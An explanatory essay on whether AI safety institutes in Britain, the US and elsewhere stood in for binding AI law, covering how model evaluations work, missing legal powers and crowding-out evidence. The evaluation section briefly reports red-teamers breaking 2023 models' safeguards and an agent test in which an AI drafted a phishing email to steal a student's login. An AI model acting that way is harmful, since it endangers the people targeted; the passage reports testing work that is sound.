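# Did government AI safety institutes take the place of binding AI law?

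## What the institutes do and what a law would add

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023. The United States created one under a presidential order issued that autumn, and Japan, France, Singapore, Canada and others either set up their own or gave the task to existing bodies. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop. In most countries, an institute can test a company's model only if the company agrees. Critics argue that governments relied on these institutes instead of passing laws binding developers. Defenders reply that a state must learn to test models before it can regulate them well. The dispute is partly about governments' motives and partly about the consequences.

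### Bletchley Park and the names that followed

The British institute began as a taskforce, which Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and his Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in April 2023 and backed with £100 million. On 26 October Sunak announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would succeed it. Donelan (2023) reported this to the chair of a House of Lords committee a week later in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*.

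The launch came at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), they recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, before and after release, for risks to national security, safety and society. The statement set out plans and shared ambitions but put no duty on any company.

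Donelan published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), on the same day. In it, ministers argued that a public tester was needed because most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that built them, where no outsider could verify the results, and because only governments could run tests that draw on secret national security knowledge. They said the institute was "not a regulator", its evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and it would bear no responsibility for any decision to release a model. Access would depend on a pledge that the leading companies had made to the taskforce. Yet ministers also wrote that a better understanding of the risks would "then inform our regulatory framework", and that the institute might develop methods for checking whether developers complied with British or foreign rules. Both sides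 of the later argument can therefore quote the document, because it leaves room for a law without promising one.

The American body started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Both institutes have changed names since:

- Britain: Foundation Model Taskforce, then Frontier AI Taskforce (2023); AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute (from 14 February 2025). "UK AISI" covers both of the last two.
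- United States: AI Safety Institute, or US AISI (from 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (from June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (in use by 12 October 2026).

The early British names come from the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, and the latest American name comes from CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The American name matches a September 2026 order in which President Trump told agencies to stop writing "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

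Ministers changed the tasks of some institutes when they renamed them, without a vote in either legislature. In February 2024 UK AISI had published a test in which a model recommended different careers to teenagers according to their parents' wealth. A year later the British science department, DSIT, announced the institute's new name in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The American change went further. From June 2025 the tasks of CAISI, the American testing body, included representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", according to the list reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand*.

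### How one evaluation runs

The institutes get access to companies' models through agreements with the developers. In August 2024 US AISI signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on suggesting safety improvements to the companies, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reported that Microsoft made similar arrangements with CAISI and UK AISI in 2026.

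The institute cannot test every model, so it has to choose. The AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it selected models by their estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used in training and how accessible the model would be.

Testers' access to models varies considerably. A tester who has only the public product sees what any customer sees, including the refusals. UK AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Its researchers remove many of the restrictions in the public versions to find out what a model could do if misused, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. Time also matters, because testers with several weeks can design experiments for a particular model, while those with a few days mostly run the ones they already have.

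The AI Safety Institute described four kinds of test. Automated assessments put large sets of questions to a model and score the answers. On 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of the models it examined rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Such tests are broad but shallow, and mainly serve to show human experts where to investigate further. In red-teaming, experts try to extract dangerous help from a model and break its safeguards. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting defeated the safeguards of 2023 models at once, while more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps a malicious person compared with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, the model receives tools and a goal and acts over many steps. In one early demonstration by METR, a research organisation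 that tests AI systems, an agent had to steal a volunteer student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from.

The institute acknowledged weaknesses in these methods. Its first study of cyberattacks relied on experts' judgement and made no comparison with people working unaided. The institute called the field a new science with virtually no established standards, and it declines to declare any system safe.

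The results go privately to the developer, with no warranty that they are accurate. The developer decides what to change, and whether and when to release. The institute may also inform ministers and, where it judges this secure, other governments. Publication comes last, and UK AISI aims to publish only a selection of results. It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game them. Some findings reach the public through the companies. In July 2026, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, noted that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found. Transformer also reported that the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June.

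### Four powers that consent does not give

At several points in this sequence, the outcome depends on the developer's goodwill. A law could replace that goodwill with powers, the most important of which are to compel access, require disclosure, order a fix and block a release.

A power to compel access would let a public body test a model even if the developer refused. Britain had no such power in the autumn of 2026. According to press reports in September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, and UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK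 given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It is doubtful that a British statute would have helped much, because none of the major developers is British. Parliament could make testing a condition of sale in Britain but would struggle to reach a model that a company kept in California.

Testers with access to a model can probe it, but a law could also require the developer to tell a regulator, the public or both what it already knows, including how it trained the model, what its own tests found, which safeguards failed and what accidents occurred. The British institute's founding document makes all information exchange voluntary, so what the institute learns depends on what it thinks to ask for and what the company is willing to share. Under a legal duty to disclose, deliberately leaving out required information would be an offence.

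Developers often fix the problems that testers find. UK AISI and CAISI have worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to find and fix weaknesses, and companies have their own reasons to want secure products. A legal power to order fixes would matter in the remaining cases, where a repair is expensive or would delay a launch, or where the company disputes the finding. In those cases, an institute can only try to persuade the company. Transformer wrote that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies was legally obliged to listen to CAISI.

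The power to block a release is the strongest of the four and the furthest from what the institutes were set up to do. A government may have this power even if its institute doesn't. In 2026 the American administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6. CAISI had the expertise and seems to have tested the Anthropic models days before they went offline, but according to Transformer it was only peripherally involved in the decisions, which other offices had the authority to make.

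For any institute, order or bill, one can ask which of the four powers it confers, on whom, and what happens to a developer that disobeys. The powers matter when a developer refuses to cooperate; until then, a body with none of them may still achieve a lot. Even a body with all four will achieve little without people who can run the tests.

### Commitments, orders, standards and laws

Politicians and journalists often call all sorts of government action on AI "rules", though these actions differ greatly in force. A voluntary commitment is a company's promise, and a company that breaks one risks its reputation and perhaps its standing with the government. The Bletchley pledges were voluntary commitments. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes others, on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight, that AI executives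 signed at the White House in September 2026.

An executive order is an American president's binding instruction to federal agencies. It can impose duties on private companies only where an existing statute gives the president that authority, and a later president can revoke it. A standard is a technical document describing a good way to do something, such as measuring a model's security. The standards that CAISI was to help industry develop are voluntary, although a legislature can make a standard compulsory by writing it into law.

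Binding AI law puts duties on AI developers and sets consequences for breaking them. The European Union's AI Act is one such law. Britain has promised a bill on the most powerful models, but it has no dedicated AI legislation and relies on existing regulators and voluntary agreements, according to International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* (August 2026).

An institute can have a statutory footing, meaning that legislation establishes its existence, tasks or powers, and still hold none of the four powers. The science committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That would make the body harder to abolish or sideline, but Transformer judged that it would in effect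 let CAISI continue its existing work with more stability. The British debate applies similar wording to the testing itself. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that Narayan had not ruled out putting testing on a statutory footing, which could oblige developers to submit to it. In either country, testing is binding only if the law stops developers from refusing it.

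### Staff and money

UK AISI is much larger than the other body. In mid-2026 the AI Security Institute gave its budget as £66 million a year and its technical staff as more than 100, and it had priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million for testing, research and the development of technical standards, and the Budget confirmed the sum, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The money came with no new legal power. The Treasury did not say over how many years the institute would receive it, so it can't simply be added to the annual budget.

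CAISI, the American body, receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, the Associated Press (2026) reported in November. FedScoop gives the same figure for fiscal 2026 and each of the two years before it, so funding stayed flat while AI models advanced. Transformer put the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it counted part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. On that basis, it estimated that the British institute had almost six times the funding of the American one, and more than three times the staff. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored the bill on CAISI, thinks it will need closer to $100 million a year.

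### The international network

In 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, the ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing session at Bletchley agreed to link their institutes. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published that year by the Centre for Future Generations, showed that the members differ widely. Britain and the United States built new bodies, Singapore used a research centre that dated from 2022, France drew on its national computing and metrology laboratories, and Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. The members compare evaluation methods and work towards common standards, but each government decides its own institute's purpose. By February 2026 the group was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety", and the AI Security Institute was publishing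 what the members agreed on and what remained open about evaluation. Among the bodies the Centre examined, only the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, had regulatory powers.

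## What it would mean for an institute to replace a law

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, wrote in *Safety first?* (2024) that several governments had set up safety institutes instead of making binding rules for advanced AI. The word "instead" could mean four things about how the two choices were connected, and each requires different evidence.

### Four ways to connect an institute with a missing law

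Substitution by intent means that a government sets up an institute, or points to one, in order to avoid passing a law. The motive is often mixed. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced the British institute and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". His reasons were that Britain had a presumption in favour of innovation, which he called a point of principle, and that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. "So, instead," he said, the government was building the capability to evaluate models. The second reason would lapse once the institute had learned enough, but the first would not. The passage therefore supports both the charge that the government was avoiding a law and the defence that it was only postponing one.

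Substitution by effect means that the institute makes a binding law less likely, later or weaker than it would otherwise have been, whatever anyone intended. Suppose a minister who wants a law founds an institute to prepare for it. Two years later she asks her colleagues for parliamentary time, but they give it to a housing bill because they believe the institute is already dealing with AI. She loses the law because of the institute, though nobody intended that. A government that would never have legislated may also use its institute to deflect awkward questions. That is substitution by intent, but it may have no effect because there would have been no law anyway.

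Sequencing means building testing expertise first and then using it to legislate. The UK government claimed to be doing this in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its reply to a public consultation. Ministers wrote that every country would ultimately need AI legislation "once understanding of risk has matured", and that the institute's technical experts would have a crucial role in working out how to regulate the most capable models. According to Computer Weekly, the reply also conceded that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk". But ministers also said they would take their time and legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do", which left the timing entirely to them. Until a government legislates, or at least visibly prepares to, outsiders cannot tell sequencing from a refusal to legislate.

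The last possibility is coexistence, in which a country has an institute and no law, but neither fact has influenced the other. India may be an example. *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World* (Sridhar, 2024) reported that the government was planning an institute without enforcement powers, and that the IT minister had previously said heavy regulation was not the way to go for India. If that was the government's position, a strict law was already unlikely before anyone planned the institute. The institute may still influence later decisions about a law, however. Sridhar, a legal academic, expected it to be India's only guiding body on AI for a while, and a temporary arrangement like that can become a reason to leave things as they are.

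### What the missing law cannot prove

An institute without a law is what one would expect to see, at least for some years, under all four possibilities. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one of them to the others. The claim of substitution by effect compares what happened with what would have happened in the same country without the institute, and nobody can observe the second. In symbols, the claim is:

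P(law | institute) < P(law | no institute)

P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given". Both sides refer to the same country over the same years and differ only in whether it has an institute. The inequality covers only whether a law arrives. A full comparison would also include the law's date and strength, since a law that comes five years late, or without the power to block a release, is less valuable. People who believe in sequencing expect the inequality to run the other way, or expect the law to be better when it comes.

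Even if the inequality holds, the institute may have been a good idea. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that an institute alone is worth 5 points of public benefit and a law alone is worth 20. Where an institute already exists, a law adds 24 to the institute's 5, because the regulator can use tests and staff that it would otherwise lack. Suppose also that founding the institute cuts the chance of a law from 40% to 30%. The expected benefits are:

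- with the institute: 5 + 0.30 × 24 = 12.2
- without it: 0.40 × 20 = 8

The institute has reduced the country's chance of a law by a quarter, but the country is still better off. The break-even chance of a law, p, satisfies 5 + p × 24 = 8, which gives p = 3/24, or 12.5%. The country would have done better without the institute only if the institute had pushed the chance of a law below 12.5%.

This result depends on inputs that critics would dispute. The Ada Lovelace Institute holds that evaluations are meaningless without the power to block dangerous releases. Taken literally, that puts the safety institute's own value at 0 instead of 5. The expected benefit with the safety institute is then 0.30 × 24 = 7.2, slightly less than the 8 without it, so founding it was a mistake. The Ada Lovelace Institute itself recommends giving the British body legal powers, not closing it. The result depends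 just as much on how likely a law was without a safety institute. If that chance was 90%, the expected benefit of having no institute is 18, and an institute worth 5 is worthwhile only if the chance of a law stays above about 54%. An institute is therefore riskier in a country that was about to legislate than in one that was not.

### Why comparing countries misleads

Counting how many countries with and without institutes have passed a law may give misleading estimates of the two probabilities, because governments choose whether to have an institute, and their reasons may also determine whether they pass a law. For example, a government that dislikes regulation may find a testing body attractive because it has no powers.

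Another invented example shows how large the error can be. Ten countries are averse to regulation and each have a 10% chance of passing an AI law. Ten others are keen on regulation and each have a 60% chance. Institutes have no effect on these chances. Eight of the averse countries and two of the keen ones set up institutes. We would expect two laws among the ten countries with institutes (8 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.60) and five among the ten without (2 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.60). Someone comparing only these totals would conclude that institutes cut the chance of a law from 50% to 20%, even though the example assumes they have no effect.

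Political scientists call this the problem of a third variable. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, illustrates it with sales of mittens and snow blowers in the northern United States, which rise and fall together because winter drives both. Here the common cause is a government's attitude to regulation. The bias can also run the other way. Governments that worry most about AI may be quicker both to found institutes and to pass laws, which would make institutes look like a step towards legislation. The international network has only ten countries and the European Union, too few cases to separate these influences statistically. A country that has both an institute and a law shows that the two are compatible, but not that the institute helped bring about the law.

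### Tracing the decisions in a single country

The alternative is to study one country closely, tracking the order in which people made decisions and the reasons they gave. Political scientists call this process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence that the researcher selects and analyses in light of particular hypotheses. Evidence is diagnostic when it fits one explanation better than its rivals.

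Van Evera grades such evidence by two properties. A prediction is certain if the evidence must exist when the explanation is true, and unique if no other known explanation makes the same prediction. The two properties combine into four kinds of test.

Substitution by effect requires that a law had some real chance of passing before the institute arrived. If no likely government would have passed one, there was nothing to replace. This requirement is a hoop test, which looks for evidence that must exist if a claim is true but could also exist if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If he was not, he is innocent, but his being there would not prove him guilty, because many other people were there too.

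A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be expected only if a hypothesis were true, but that might be missing even then. A suspect found holding a smoking gun just after the shot is almost certainly guilty, though a suspect without one may be guilty too. For substitution by intent, the smoking gun would be a cabinet paper that recommended an institute to head off a bill. Its absence would prove little, because officials with such a motive have good reason not to write it down. Van Evera describes the same difficulty in a dispute over the Spanish-American War of 1898. Some historians reject the theory that American leaders conspired to start the war, because the leaders' diaries and letters never mention a plot. Conspiracy theorists answer that good conspirators leave no records.

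Evidence that is both certain and unique, such as a bank camera's film of the robbers' faces, settles a question either way, but it is rare. Most evidence is neither certain nor unique, and Van Evera calls it a "straw in the wind". Several pieces of such evidence can still make a reasonable case if they all support the same conclusion.

Collier warns against treating these categories as rigid, using an example from the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a dead racehorse trainer had a surgical knife with him. If the knife is extraordinary, it nearly proves that he meant to harm the horse; if it is only a little odd, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, Sunak's "instead" is strong evidence if he meant the word exactly, but very weak evidence if it was a speechwriter's link between two paragraphs. In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends newer methods that treat the strength of evidence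 as a matter of degree. They use Bayesian reasoning to judge how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another.

### Five questions for every case

Applied to the institutes, process tracing comes down to five questions.

1. Did officials give the institute as a reason not to legislate? A clear statement to that effect is the best available evidence of intent, especially if the speaker had no reason to make it in public. It is weaker evidence of effect, because ministers who have already decided against a law may cite the institute as a convenient excuse. Silence counts only slightly against intent, for the reason that the missing diaries do.

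2. Did the government drop a planned law when the institute came? The timing can rule out a claim, because an institute cannot have caused ministers to abandon a bill before anyone had proposed the institute. If the bill died afterwards, the institute becomes a suspect, but so does anything else that changed at the time, such as the party in power. A government that never planned a law fails this question without clearing the institute, which may have kept the idea from coming up.

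3. What else explains the missing law? Candidates include lobbying by developers, fear of driving investment abroad, pressure from another government and a crowded legislative timetable. Finding one of them at work does not always acquit the institute. As *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) explains, rival explanations may exclude each other, but they may also operate independently and produce the outcome together. Lobbyists might have weakened a bill that the institute had already made seem less urgent. The institute's influence becomes doubtful only if the other causes would have been enough without it.

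4. Did the institute help with a law or argue for one? This is the main test of sequencing, and statements of purpose, such as the British ministers' promise that the institute's findings would inform regulation, are not enough to pass it. Better evidence would be staff seconded to draft a bill, test results that lawmakers cited, or a legal duty that relied on the institute's methods. Public advocacy is a less useful sign, since an institute inside a ministry can rarely campaign for a law that its minister has not adopted.

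5. Did demand for a law fall afterwards? Opinion polls, parliamentary questions and the positions of campaign groups can all show a change, and experiments can test whether news of voluntary action lowers public support for regulation. The answer may depend on how well the voluntary arrangement seems to work. By May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute was citing reports that three of the four main developers had not given the British institute the early access it had asked for, and it used them to argue for statutory powers. In that case the institute's difficulties gave campaigners a reason to demand a law. An institute that appeared to be succeeding might have done more to quiet them.

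## How voluntary testing could weaken the demand for law

Governments rarely pass a difficult law unless somebody presses them to. An institute could make a law less likely by easing that pressure in four ways. Voters and legislators may come to believe that the problem is being handled. Developers may cooperate with the testers to avoid stricter rules. A government whose institute depends on the developers' goodwill has a reason not to upset them. And the experts whom a government needs for a bill may be busy running tests. Social scientists have studied the first two effects for more than twenty years, mostly in environmental policy. The case for the last two, which arise inside government, rests almost entirely on reasoning.

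### Reassurance

People weighing a burdensome policy consider, at least roughly, what it would add to existing measures. When a less burdensome measure against the same problem appears, the first policy seems to add less, and support for it may drop even if the new measure achieves little. Social scientists call this crowding out.

For *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people in Japan about four years after a national campaign had urged the public to save electricity following the Fukushima nuclear accident. Half of them read about the campaign and ticked off the energy-saving steps they had taken, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. The others read the description without a checklist, or read nothing. People who had filled in the checklist were about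 13% less likely to support a tax increase on carbon emissions, and Stanford News (2017) reported that support fell regardless of political ideology. Since both groups had lived through the campaign, Werfel measured the effect of being reminded of saving energy rather than the effect of saving it.

A safety institute is a government measure, so a closer parallel is a weak public policy offered alongside a strong one. In 2019 three behavioural scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on such a pair. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The weak one was a "nudge", a measure that steers people without forbidding anything. Electricity companies would enrol households in green energy plans unless they opted out. Participants imagined that they were policymakers. In the early experiments, some could only accept or reject the tax, while others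 could choose the tax, the green default, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the default. In the later experiments, the researchers varied which policy they asked about first.

| Participants | How the green default came in | Chose the tax without the default or before hearing of it | Chose the tax with the default on offer or after deciding on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people | Offered alongside the tax | 70% | 55% |
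| 401 people | Offered alongside the tax | 72% | 63% |
| 399 people, told the tax would raise the cost of heating and transport | Offered alongside the tax | 46% | 38% |
| 402 people, told the same | Offered alongside the tax | 45% | 26% |
| 409 people | Asked about before the tax | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Asked about before the tax | 76% | 59% |
| 379 people | Asked about before the tax | 70% | 60% |

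Support for the tax fell in every comparison, by 8 to 19 percentage points, though the three smallest drops were not statistically significant by the usual standard. To test whether people simply disliked adopting two policies at once, the researchers replaced the green default with a retirement savings default, which addresses a different problem. Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44%. Asking about the tax first did not reduce support for the green default. The policy graduates, more than half of whom had held jobs that touched on public policy, reacted much like the other participants.

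In the last experiment the researchers tried to undo the effect by telling some participants, before asking about the tax, how little the green default would do to cut emissions. Support for the tax recovered from 60% to 72%, and the default remained about as popular as before. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes worked equally well. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. British ministers did something like this when they wrote that their institute's findings would inform regulation. The institute also declines to call any model safe. If the experiments are a guide, such statements limit how much the testing reassures people, at least the few who read them.

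Later studies have had mixed results. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, studied 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Those who read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste then supported climate policy less than those who had read nothing. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports that the drop was more likely for climate measures, such as higher fuel prices, than for pest control to protect wildlife. However, the psychology paper *Moderating spillover* reports that reflecting on one's own sustainable behaviour rarely harms support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only for policies described to participants as imposing costs on individuals and not on industry. That condition matters for AI because the direct costs of a law on frontier models would fall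 on a handful of companies.

### Firms that do just enough

Companies may also set out to provide reassurance. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this choice as a game in which firms first decide how far to restrain themselves. Campaigners see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the political process settles how strict the law is. Because the firms can foresee this, they consider how much voluntary restraint would make lobbying not worth its cost.

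A simplified version with a fixed chance of success shows the arithmetic. Let L be the amount of precaution that a law would require, s the amount that firms adopt voluntarily, q the chance that lobbying succeeds, b the value campaigners place on each unit of precaution, and K the cost of lobbying. Campaigners lobby only if

q × b × (L − s) > K

Suppose a law would require an industry to adopt 60 units, each worth £1 million to campaigners. Lobbying costs the campaigners £15 million and succeeds half the time. If the firms do nothing, the campaigners can expect to gain 0.5 × 60 = £30 million, so they lobby. If the firms voluntarily adopt 30 units, lobbying can win only the other 30. The expected gain falls to 0.5 × 30 = £15 million, which only covers the cost, so the campaigners don't lobby.

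Suppose that the first 30 units cost the firms £0.5 million each and the next 30 cost £1.5 million each. Complying with the law would cost them £60 million, so with even odds of a law their expected cost is £30 million. Adopting the first 30 units voluntarily costs £15 million. The firms therefore volunteer, and the chance of a law falls from 50% to zero.

This can leave the campaigners better off. They get 30 units, worth £30 million, without spending anything. If the firms had done nothing, lobbying would have left the campaigners with £30 million − £15 million = £15 million. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* argues that crowding out a law can sometimes be good for society, because self-regulation saves the cost of the political fight. It adds that the gains may be smaller than those from government regulation, and that they depend on the firms' effort being genuine.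 If the firms in the example appeared to adopt 30 units but really adopted 10, the campaigners would still not lobby, and would end up worse off than if they had.

If lobbying cost only £5 million, the firms would need to adopt 50 units to prevent it, at a cost of £45 million, so they would do better to risk a law being passed. Firms can pre-empt a law when campaigning is expensive and the public is only moderately likely to win.

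Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett wrote about firms and the public, without a government tester, but one can be added to the example. Suppose public testing is worth 20 units to the campaigners. The firms then need to add only 10 more to keep them from campaigning, which costs £5 million, and taxpayers pay for the testing. The institute has made it cheaper for the firms to avoid a law. But a tester may also publish alarming findings, which raises the odds of a law. At odds of 75%, the firms in the original example would have to adopt 40 units instead of 30. Whether an institute helps the firms in this example therefore depends on how reassuring its findings are and how much of them the public sees.

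Voluntary action can affect when a law passes as well as whether it passes. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models self-regulation and boycotts over time. Where a regulator is active, firms regulate themselves to pre-empt public rules, while activists start and continue boycotts to make those rules more likely. Self-regulation saves administrative costs in the model but leads to delays, according to the paper's summary at Northwestern University's business school. If firms only postpone a law, that is still substitution by effect.

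The best test of whether voluntary programmes weaken demand for regulation is *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018). It reports experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups whose demands lead to environmental laws. Participants learned about voluntary environmental programmes that companies had adopted, and the researchers measured how this affected their demand for government regulation. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In a 2019 article for Stanford's business school, Malhotra suggested that stock exchanges' circuit breakers, which halt trading in a crash, may similarly forestall a tax.

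If the same holds for AI, an agreement that covers all the leading developers would reassure people more than one that prominent developers have not joined. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all given government testers access to models. Each new developer that signs makes the testing more useful and, on this evidence, might make a law seem less necessary. A refusal has the opposite effect. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that testers lacked access when it argued for legal powers.

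Firms may also have more modest aims than defeating a law. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, under which the American environmental regulator asked companies to cut toxic emissions voluntarily. They list several possible motives for these cuts, including deterring environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards and attracting less attention from inspectors. AI developers may also benefit directly from testing, because government experts find weaknesses in their products. Cooperation alone is therefore poor evidence that a company wants to prevent a law.

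### Goodwill and scarce experts

An institute without legal powers needs developers' continued consent to test their models. Once the government has presented access to frontier models as an achievement, the minister responsible also needs that access to continue. If the minister then announces a bill that developers dislike, they could withdraw access at once, while the bill's power to compel testing might not take effect for a year or more. The institute would then know least about the models while Parliament was relying on its knowledge. To avoid this, a cautious minister might delay the bill or let developers soften it.

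The fear of losing access may not be decisive. A developer that locked out a public tester during a debate about compulsory testing would strengthen the case for compulsion and lose the tester's free security work. If ministers worry about losing access, the obvious remedy is a law that requires developers to grant it. An official or minister naming continued access as a reason to delay or weaken a bill would show that this fear does weaken the demand for law.

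Voluntary testing could also draw experts away from legislation. Few people can both judge a frontier model and explain it to a minister, and testing takes up their time. Ministers also have limited attention, which they may give to summits and testing agreements. But most of the institute's engineers would probably never have joined a team drafting a bill, which mainly needs lawyers and policy officials. Where the main constraint is parliamentary time, moving engineers would not help. This looks like the weakest of the four mechanisms, and a government could fix it by hiring.

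Even if voluntary schemes were proven to be linked to missing laws, the lack of law might have led to the schemes. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) examines schemes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. These schemes are closer to a safety institute than anything a company does alone. Earlier economists had treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt inefficient regulation. In Lyon's model, they may instead be weak tools that governments fall back on when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. In that case, abolishing the scheme would not produce the tax.

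### From carbon taxes to AI models

None of these experiments is about AI, and none includes a public body that inspects companies and can find fault with them. Such a body could either weaken or strengthen the demand for law. People may trust a government tester more than a company's promise, which would make them more complacent. But a tester can also report problems that lead to a law, which a household checklist or a green energy plan cannot do.

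The carbon tax also differs from AI law in that supporting it meant accepting higher bills, which gave participants a personal reason to prefer a painless alternative. Voters have much less to lose from a law on frontier models, but ministers may fear that strict rules will drive investment away. The institute lets ministers act on the problem with little sacrifice, as the green default did for participants. Crowding out may therefore be stronger inside cabinets than among the public, and Malhotra and colleagues found it among officials too.

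The experiments also exaggerate the effect in one respect, because the people whose support fell had just read about the weaker measure, or been reminded of it, when they gave an opinion on the strong one. Outside a survey, many voters have probably never heard of UK AISI or CAISI, so the institutes cannot reassure them. Legislators and campaigners do know about the institutes, which again suggests looking for the effect among legislators and campaigners.

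An inexpensive survey experiment could test whether voluntary testing weakens support for a binding law. Researchers could tell one group that a public body tests AI models by agreement with the developers, tell a second group nothing, and ask both whether they support such a law. A third group could read that one developer had refused testing. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Demand for a law since 2023

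About a year after Labour came to power in Britain, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported a YouGov survey in which nearly four in five Britons supported creating an AI regulator and three-quarters wanted the institute to have statutory regulatory powers. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the national interest on safety. City AM also reported 96% support for audits of powerful systems, 95% for a power to shut down unsafe AI and 90% for approval before developers train frontier models.

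The last three figures are suspiciously high, given that about a fifth of the public did not support having a regulator at all. They may come only from people who did, or from questions to which few people would say no. City AM gave no date, sample size or wording for the poll, so it is safer to rely on the two lower numbers. Even on those numbers, three-quarters of the public want the institute to have legal powers, so its existence can have turned at most a quarter against the idea. A lack of majority support does not explain the absence of a British law.

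A single poll, however, cannot show whether support rose or fell after November 2023. Pollsters would need to ask the same question before and after the institute opened, and preferably in a country without an institute as well. Even if a steady majority kept telling pollsters that they favour a law, they might care less about it and stop writing to their MPs. In the model, lobbying depends on how much people expect to gain from a law, not on whether they approve of it.

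American evidence is more informative about how much people care. In an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives a figure of 56% from one exit poll, probably the same survey. The firm also counted more than 40 voter-approved ballot measures to restrict data centres. Lau and colleagues read the poll result as an apparent mandate to address AI. But the question combined AI with data centres, so voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue models would have given the same answer. It also did not cover whether voters wanted a law on frontier models or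 which powers such a law should contain.

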